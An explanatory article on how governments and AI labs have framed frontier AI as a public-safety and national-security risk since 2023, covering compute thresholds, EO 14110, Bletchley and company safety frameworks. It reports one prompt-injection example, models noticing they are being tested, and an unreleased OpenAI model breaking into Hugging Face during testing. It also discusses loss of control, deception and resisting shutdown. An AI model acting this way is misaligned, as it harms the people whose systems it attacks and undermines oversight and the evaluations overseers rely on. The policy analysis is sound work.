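# Public-safety and national-security risks from frontier AI: how governments and labs have framed them since 2023

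## What do "frontier AI", "public safety" and "national security" mean here?

"Frontier AI" usually means general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have increasingly described these models as a danger to public safety and national security. They worry most about misuse, where people deliberately use a model to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack, and about loss of control, where an AI system acts outside the oversight of the people responsible for it. Company safety policies, laws, international reports and restrictions on who may use some models are now based on that description. But people often use these terms to mean different things, and a policy that follows from one meaning can undercut another.

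### Where the frontier lies

A frontier model is a kind of foundation model. Developers train a foundation model on broad data, usually by having it predict the next word or word fragment in enormous amounts of text and code, and other people can then adapt it to many tasks. A customer-service chatbot and a coding assistant may run on the same foundation model. Nobody has settled which foundation models count as frontier models. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (November 2026) still lists several competing definitions, including that the term is hype. In practice, people draw the line by training compute, capability, or how close a model is to the best existing one.

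Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The usual thresholds are 10^25 operations, in the EU's AI Act, and 10^26, in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach 10^25 in under twelve days and 10^26 in about four months.

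Lawmakers like to define frontier AI by compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it afterwards. This also spares small firms, because the most compute-intensive models already cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train in 2023, when Toner and Fist, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), ran workshops on the definition. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that compute is a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk.

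One problem with a fixed compute threshold is that more and more models exceed it as AI improves, so it stops singling out the frontier. When US officials chose 10^26, no model had reached that figure, and they wanted to flag whatever came next. The first to reach it was probably Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For the lower European threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

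Meanwhile, increasingly capable models fall below the thresholds. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model as capable and dangerous as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below both thresholds.

Developers have also found ways to make models more capable that the compute count misses or undervalues. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built from GPT-4o through extra training in step-by-step reasoning. That training likely took less than a tenth of the original compute. Together with more time to reason before answering, it raised the score on a test of hard science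 questions from 48% to 77%. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, and current rules typically leave the large model's compute out of the small model's total. None of the compute thresholds surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model performs when it answers.

A fixed threshold also encourages evasion. Toner and Fist compare the US rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments. A similar threshold in 1990s US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed it, the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and the measure itself eventually became obsolete. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sensibly concludes that if governments use compute at all,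 they should use it as an inexpensive first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look.

Defining the frontier by capability removes one of the two stand-ins. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), the paper that popularised the term, defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It uses "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and good tests are hard to design even then.

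Toner and Fist objected instead that, as the field advances, a fixed danger threshold will come to cover models far behind the best, which "frontier" no longer describes. The definition also leaves out narrow systems, some of which are dangerous. Researchers once had a drug-discovery program search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it returned over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would leave such programs to more targeted laws.

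Defining "frontier" by a model's distance from the best existing model is closest to what the word suggests. In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Under this definition, the set of frontier models changes as the field advances. Toner and Fist distinguish a "thin" frontier, which includes only models of unprecedented ability or scale, from a "thicker" one that also includes models slightly behind.

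The Forum's definition can exclude a model that is just as dangerous as one it used to cover. Suppose a model that can break into hospital networks goes into wide use. A new model released a year later that only matches its capabilities falls outside the definition, even though it can also break into hospital networks.

Toner and Fist still preferred a moving definition because the newest models have the most uncertain abilities. They argued that governments should at least know about these models in advance, perhaps through a register. That is a good argument for reporting duties but a weaker one for rules about a particular danger, which have to cover any model with the relevant ability, including cheap old ones.

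### Framing

Deciding to regulate "the frontier" means deciding what to worry about. Robert Entman, a communication scholar, defined framing in 1993 as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient to promote a particular view of the problem, its causes, how to judge it morally and how to treat it. His example was American news during the Cold War, which presented foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause and recommended supporting the other side.

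Two frames dominate the debate over frontier AI. In the public-safety frame, a model could cause large-scale death, injury or damage, and the remedies resemble those for aircraft or medicines, such as testing before release and accident reporting. In the national-security frame, a model is a matter for defence, intelligence and law enforcement because of the threat from enemies, rivals or criminals, and the remedies include secrecy and export controls. Scholars call it securitisation when an issue comes to be treated as an urgent threat that justifies exceptional measures. Both frames focus on the newest and largest models. Toner and Fist warned that algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job losses mostly arise from other systems, and that policymakers who looked only at the frontier would neglect these harms.

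### Safety and security

In engineering, safety means protection from faults and accidents, and security means protection from adversaries. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to check for errors. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, an eavesdropper who can alter the message and write a new checksum to match. Alice needs a code computed with a secret key that only she and Bob hold. An AI system can likewise have safety or security without the other. A self-driving car may drive well in normal conditions but be vulnerable to a hacker taking control, and a medical system may keep its data secure while giving biased advice.

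Usage is much looser than this. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, notes that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security. A translator therefore has to choose between two English words with different political associations. The Center was writing just after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and it compared focusing only on misuse to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is.

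Misuse doesn't fit neatly under either safety or security. Lin and colleagues define AI security as the resilience of an AI system against attacks on it. By that definition, tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards is an attack, but asking a model without safeguards for help with a computer virus is not, because the model is working as its developer built it and the victim is somebody else. Governments that speak of security usually mean national security, which may involve protecting a model or protecting people from it.

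### Four meanings of national security

In debates about AI, "national security" covers at least four worries: harm that someone does with a model, theft or copying of a model, falling behind a rival state, and unreliable AI inside the military. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, discusses cyberattacks, stolen models, a squandered American lead and large-scale malfunction within a few paragraphs. The differences between these worries become clear when there is a decision to make, such as how to handle a new model that finds software flaws better than most experts do.

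Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is such a model. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. By the announcement in April, it had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack.

If the worry is that people will use a model to do harm, the obvious remedy is to restrict its use. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find flaws in software, a skill that criminals or hostile states could use to attack hospitals and power grids. Anthropic kept the model off general release and gave it to eleven partner organisations, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

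An access list offers little protection if someone steals the model. A trained model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it without the developer's permission. Mahmood argues that no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its best model, and that the thief could easily remove the safeguards with further training. Addressing this concern means strengthening computer security and tightening control over who can reach the weights.

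Officials who fear falling behind a rival, which in Washington means China, draw almost the opposite lesson from the same model. They see it as an asset and want to release it faster, use it across government and industry, and move on to the next one. Mahmood wants to deregulate AI infrastructure and speed up adoption to widen the American lead. Anthropic made a version of this argument on the same page where it explained why it would not release the model to the public, writing that such capabilities are another reason why the US and its allies must keep a "decisive lead".

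Now suppose a military cyber unit wants to use the model. The danger is that it fails and harms the unit's own side. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) cites two earlier software-era examples: in 1991 a software error in a Patriot missile battery let a Scud missile through, killing 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. Engineers can't trace the rules in a neural network as they can in conventional software, and a network that has learned the wrong goal may look fine in tests and do more damage as it gets more capable.

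The remedy is to test models before militaries adopt them, but the tests are becoming less reliable. On some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be facing a test, up from less than 10% for its predecessor. The reliability of military AI also gets less attention than weapons of mass destruction. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that the policy debate has narrowed to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, while commercial models are already spreading into military surveillance and targeting.

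Restricting use and guarding the weights support each other, but restriction conflicts with speed. A model limited to an access list strengthens its own country more slowly and takes longer to reach defenders, since finding a flaw to fix it takes the same skill as finding it to exploit it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced cyber tools. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On that forecast, restriction gives defenders little more than some time to patch their software.

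Protecting a model's weights can make the model harder to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the weights and internal workings among the things outside assessors may need to examine. Each additional person with that access increases the risk of a leak, so the paper calls for privacy-preserving access.

The most open conflict is between speed and testing. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by CNAS, the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the goals its makers intended. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) had already argued the reverse, that rapid adoption at lowered safety standards may be what puts the US military at a disadvantage against China.

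## How did public safety become the frame for frontier AI in 2023?

Before 2023, most AI policy dealt with harms that automated systems were already causing. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, from October 2022, set out five non-binding principles in response to biased hiring software, unfair credit algorithms and unreliable hospital systems. Under these principles, automated systems should work safely, treat people equally, respect their privacy, explain decisions and let people reach a human being. The EU's draft AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, was closer to a product-safety law. Its first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, combines the smooth running of the European market with protection of "health, safety and fundamental rights".

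Both texts sorted AI mainly by what people use it for, so a simple formula that decides who gets a flat would deserve more attention than an advanced chatbot that nobody relies on. The draft Act placed its heaviest duties on uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The Blueprint covered any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services, because harm occurs "even with less technologically sophisticated tools".

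### From extinction to bioweapons

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one ChatGPT first ran on, in March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It cited risks ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation, but no major lab paused.

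On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. The statement was easy to sign because it asked for no particular policy, and it left out the earlier concerns about jobs and propaganda. It also grouped AI with two dangers that government health and defence agencies already dealt with.

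People in Washington had begun to discuss licensing AI. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank with long ties to the US military, wanted a licensing regime that would stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency to license the most capable models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appeared before the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July. The *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) sorts the risks by when they would arrive. It lists bias, privacy, copyright and misinformation as existing problems. In two or three years, it warns, models might be good enough at science and engineering for people to use them for large-scale destruction, especially through biology. The most distant risk is loss of control, which at worst could threaten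 all of humanity.

Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the middle group of risks. He had signed the extinction statement and thought the long-term risks "at least potentially real", but he considered them too abstract and distant to make policy about directly. He suggested that it might be best to practise on more imminent dangers. This largely explains how concern about extinction led to policy on bioweapons.

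Amodei presented little evidence publicly. Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether language models could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that require expertise and are not on Google or in textbooks. He said current models could supply some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He described the work only in outline and offered senators private briefings, so outsiders could not check it.

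The warning was an extrapolation. According to Amodei, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these figures give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 400 times over two years. They measure the inputs to training, and no known formula converts them into a model's ability to supply the missing steps in building a weapon. Amodei told senators that AI could not yet help anyone build such a weapon, but members of both parties still expressed alarm, Reuters reported.

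Amodei's remedies combined public safety and national security. He compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill if badly designed, and wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release. He said national-security risks "should have top priority" in the tests, which "could also cover" bias, misinformation and privacy. He also wanted the US to secure the whole supply chain, from chip-making machines to the models on companies' servers, to keep its lead and keep the technology from "bad actors".

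### The case for regulating frontier models

The fullest argument for the new approach had appeared earlier that month in a paper by Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They asked why governments should regulate the model itself if the law already covers AI in risky settings such as policing or power stations, as the draft EU Act would. They answered with three problems that make one another worse.

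One challenge Anderljung and colleagues described was the "unexpected capabilities problem." A language model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Researchers had seen this with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that researchers already disagreed about whether these jumps are real or result from how the skills are measured.

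The argument doesn't depend on the answer, though. A general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all, and people keep finding ways to make a model more capable after its release, such as training it further on specialist data, connecting it to a search engine or asking it to reason step by step. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction, and a developer could miss a dangerous ability just as easily.

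Even if the developer knows about the ability, it still has to stop people from misusing it, which Anderljung and colleagues called the deployment safety problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in material a model reads, such as an email that tells an AI assistant to send out its owner's private data. The developer often can't tell a good request from a bad one, because a company announcement and a piece of propaganda may call for the same writing skill, and whether the text is harmful depends on circumstances outside the model.

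The last difficulty was proliferation. Running a frontier model costs far less than training it, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues collected examples of how fast models spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. A month later a Stanford team spent less than $600 on turning LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT. Later research suggested that the imitation was weaker than ChatGPT. It took about two years for anyone to publish a copy of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

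A company could release a model without knowing that it can, say, help design a pathogen. Someone could then discover the ability and get past the safeguards, and by then criminals or hostile states that no regulator can reach may have copies. Rules that apply only where people use the model would come too late, so Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to begin while the developer was still training it.

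The reasoning is sound if dangerous abilities do arise, but it gives little indication of whether or when they will. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no model then in use appeared to have the kind of abilities they feared, and they listed the timing among their main uncertainties. Their case for precaution is persuasive to the extent that one thinks the next generation of models might be dangerous and that nobody could undo the damage.

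"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed starting with safety standards, written jointly by developers, academics and civil society, that could later become law. Developers would assess a model's dangerous abilities, let outside experts test it, match the conditions of release to the risk, and reassess the model as people learned more about it. Under the proposal, a chatbot that can handle school biology would need no special restrictions. But if an assistant could design a virus capable of causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID and order its manufacture, the paper said its developer should keep it from the public, guard it against theft and consider deleting it.

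Anderljung and colleagues also counted an ability as dangerous only if it makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. If anyone can already look up how to make a particular weapon, a chatbot that repeats the instructions adds little danger. This added danger later became known as marginal risk.

The paper also proposed registration and reporting, backed by audits and whistleblower protection, so that regulators would know what developers were doing. To make companies comply, governments could begin with voluntary certification, then give a regulator the power to impose fines, and eventually require a licence to release a frontier model or even to train one. Licensing at such an early stage has precedents. In the US, flying an experimental aircraft requires a special certificate, and laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must generally register with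 the government. But Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive, and warned that a licensing system could entrench the largest companies or give governments powers they could abuse.

The proposal treated frontier regulation as "one part of a broader policy portfolio" and left a great deal to other laws. It said that governments should deal urgently with the harms of existing systems by other means, and that companies that make DNA to order should screen for dangerous sequences whatever happened with AI. The argument is compatible with concern about problems such as biased hiring software, but it doesn't help solve them.

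### Promises from the companies

Governments were already moving in the same direction. On 21 July the White House announced *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, agreed to by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. The first is to have experts attack new models to find flaws (red-teaming), in order to guard against "significant national security threats".

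The companies agreed to look at whether a model could make biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain, help with hacking, control physical equipment or copy itself. The list ends with an older worry, "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination", and the companies also promised research on bias and privacy. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, welcomed the deal in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and picked out the testing for "bio, cyber, self-replication, and so on".

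The promises were weaker than they looked, because those about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any yet released. That excluded GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and the models behind every other chatbot then in use. A company behind the leaders could also release a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without these promises applying to it. When eight more companies signed up in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) fixed this second gap by covering any new model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

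Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July, five days after the White House announcement and one day after Amodei's testimony. They promised to develop tests, agree on good practice and share information about risks with one another and with governments. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the founding announcement, describes the danger only vaguely. The companies wanted to "minimize potential risks", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said AI must remain "under human control".

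The founders were more careful about whom to admit. Members had to develop and deploy frontier models, which the Forum then defined as models that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excluded every existing model, including the founders' own. The Forum has since replaced it with the 12-month comparison described earlier. In the Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) suggested that the Forum might be the first true AI lobby.

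### The British summit

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited governments and companies to an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in early November. His officials prepared for it by publishing a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, which they said was not government policy. The paper is much more tentative than Amodei's testimony or the extinction statement.

The paper's discussion of particular risks starts with societal harms, among them misinformation, lost jobs and bias in recruitment, lending and health care. It then covers misuse, saying that frontier AI might help people "perform cyberattacks, run disinformation campaigns and design biological or chemical weapons". The UK government noted that experts disagreed about the size of the biological risk. It was also unclear whether the models added anything to a web search, because no study had yet controlled for that. Three months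 earlier, Amodei had told senators that models could supply knowledge that people couldn't find on Google, but the UK government evidently didn't regard the matter as settled.

The UK government listed loss of control last, calling it "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", and described two ways it might happen. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better at making them, until taking control back becomes too difficult. Or a system with goals its makers didn't intend could seek influence by manipulating people or breaking into computers. The government thought the models available then were too weak for this, though it saw early signs of the relevant skills.

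The British paper also made the economic case for government involvement more fully than Anderljung and colleagues had. A company that cuts corners on safety releases its product sooner, while the rest of society bears most of the harm if something goes wrong, much as with carbon emissions. Competitors then feel pressure to do the same. This argument applies to biased models as well as dangerous ones. The UK government also treated discrimination as a kind of alignment problem, since a biased system behaves in a way its developers didn't intend. Few documents from that year try as hard to connect the two agendas.

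On 1 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that could amplify disinformation. Unlike Anderljung and colleagues, they defined frontier AI to include some narrow systems that could cause comparable harm.

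The Bletchley signatories also mentioned AI in housing, employment, education and justice. They said that human rights, fairness, privacy and bias needed attention, and called all of these issues "critically important". But both points on their agenda for frontier AI concerned safety: building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and developing national policies that included testing. On the older issues, they mostly welcomed work going on elsewhere. Before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and other critics had protested that it was sidelining the people AI already affected.

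On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments met with companies to discuss testing models. *Safety Testing* (2023), the summit chair's report published by the UK government, lists ten countries and the EU as participants, together with firms such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China, which had joined the Declaration the day before, is not on the list.

### Executive Order 14110

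On 30 October, just before the summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order brought the danger that researchers and companies had been describing into American law through the term "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" is an old export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses.

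To fit the definition, a model had to have broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that posed "a serious risk to security", including economic security, or to public health and safety. Biden gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain CBRN weapons
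- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

A model still counted as frontier AI if its developer had added safeguards, because of the deployment safety problem. A user may get around the safeguards, or someone may steal the model and remove them.

Anderljung and colleagues had given four examples of dangerous abilities in July, and three of them recognisably reappear in the order's definition, including the phrase about deception and obfuscation. The wording is close enough to suggest that the order's drafters had read the paper. They added radiological and nuclear weapons to the biological and chemical ones, and left out the fourth example, highly persuasive disinformation. Biden dealt with fake content separately, through labels that would show where it came from. The definition therefore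 listed dangers that a defence or intelligence official would find familiar.

Until the Commerce Department settled on a better test, the order used compute to decide who had to report. The rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure Anderljung and colleagues had offered as an example. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if their machines together could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, which is fast enough to reach 10^26 in less than twelve days.

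Developers had to tell the government what they were training or planned to train, who held the model weights, and how they were protecting the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of their red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws or replicate itself. In July, the companies had promised to test for most of these capabilities. The reporting rules turned part of that voluntary promise into a legal duty, but nobody needed the government's permission to train or release a model.

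Biden put the public-safety frame into force through national-security law, partly because Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. To justify the demand, he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over private industry, and cited "the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". He also relied on a national emergency over foreign hacking, which President Obama had declared in 2015, to have the Commerce Department propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

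Safety and security came first among Biden's eight guiding principles, but the other seven covered competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and international leadership. On civil rights, he promised to build on the Blueprint and not to tolerate AI that disadvantages people who already face unequal treatment. This older agenda took up a large part of the order but had less new legal force. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations would soon have to tell the government how it guarded the weights, while a company selling software to rank job applicants mostly had to obey existing discrimination laws.

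## Which harms count as severe in company frameworks and in law?

Biden's executive order applied to models that posed "a serious risk to security", but did not specify how many deaths or how much damage would make a risk serious. AI companies and legislators have since set thresholds ranging from about 50 casualties to the destabilisation of the whole world. The companies set theirs in safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a developer looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them.

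These frameworks began as voluntary promises. California now requires large developers to publish one, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must submit one to the European Commission's AI Office. California can also fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

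### How a company framework works

METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve company frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In most of them, the company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, tests its models against that threshold, and promises not to go further without safeguards once a model crosses it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes each step in unusual detail.

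OpenAI first uses five criteria to choose which abilities to track. There must be a plausible route from the ability to harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI therefore does not track an ability if nobody knows how to measure it, or if the harm it could cause builds up slowly and can still be reversed, however many people could be harmed.

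Each tracked ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice (someone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, or if it could make a biological threat from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help.

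OpenAI then tests a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. The first tests are automated. For biological weapons, they cover five stages, from the initial idea to release of the agent, including practical matters such as fixing a failed laboratory procedure. A score above a preset level can lead to slower, more expensive checks, for example by outside experts or in a real laboratory. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

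Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what they are. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI had to apply its top threshold, Critical, in the summer of 2026. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Several experts said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) that the attack appeared to put OpenAI's models at the Critical level for cyberattacks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical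 capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a separate model, Astra, might also have reached that level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The threshold slowed OpenAI down. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing.

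But the episode also exposed two weaknesses. OpenAI had underestimated what the model that attacked Hugging Face could do, so it was not monitoring the model. A threshold is little use if the company doesn't notice a model approaching it. OpenAI had also predicted in its 2025 framework that it would update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced a rewrite only in August, when it already suspected that Astra had reached that level.

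### What the companies track

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all have thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind and Microsoft also include radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI moved those to a list of research topics in 2025, arguing that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and that fissile material is hard to get. The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also cover only chemical and biological weapons, but a version from March 2025 had a threshold for all four kinds.

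Four of the five companies track cyberattacks. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for them, even though the company kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic says its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that it deals with other concerns elsewhere.

The companies differ most over loss of control. Anthropic has one threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the work of the people relying on them, and another for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI tracks self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI, and treats a model's ability to copy itself or resist shutdown as a research topic. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers automated research and misalignment. Microsoft's 2025 framework tracks advanced autonomy, but Meta's 2025 framework covers only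 cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

Of the five companies, only OpenAI puts figures on severe harm in its main framework. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst possible outcomes, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says it deliberately avoids any legal definition. For new chemical and biological weapons, it asks whether the consequences could be as bad as those of COVID-19.

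Google DeepMind identifies the ways a model could cause severe harm and sets its threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. In April 2026 it added a lower tier for harm that is "significant" but less than severe. Microsoft refers to threats to national security and large-scale threats to public safety. Meta's test is the hardest to meet because a model reaches the top level only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, which excludes a Meta model if a rival's model could do the same.

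Thresholds can be quite exact even where the harm is vague. One of Anthropic's criteria for automated AI research measures the pace of AI progress without specifying how much harm would follow. It is met if automation plausibly doubles that pace, fitting two years' progress into one. If developers would normally achieve a ninefold improvement in a year, meeting the criterion would require about an 81-fold improvement, since 9 × 9 = 81.

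OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes its top threshold, which was content persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, arguing that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not meet the criteria for tracking. It kept its rules against political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations.

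Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that the need for a wider response did not excuse OpenAI from having its own, which seems right. The company also never said which of its five criteria persuasion had failed. It probably wasn't severity, because a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could surely contribute to thousands of deaths. Persuasion may have failed instead because it is hard to measure and its effects are often gradual.

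Google did the opposite five months later. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had added "harmful manipulation", meaning the misuse of a model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. In May 2026 OpenAI returned to the subject in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law. The EU's code requires companies to assess manipulation. OpenAI set three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and preferred monitoring for misuse after release to testing models beforehand.

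The companies have also made their promises depend more on what their competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to on its own. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors have strong safeguards and it doesn't.

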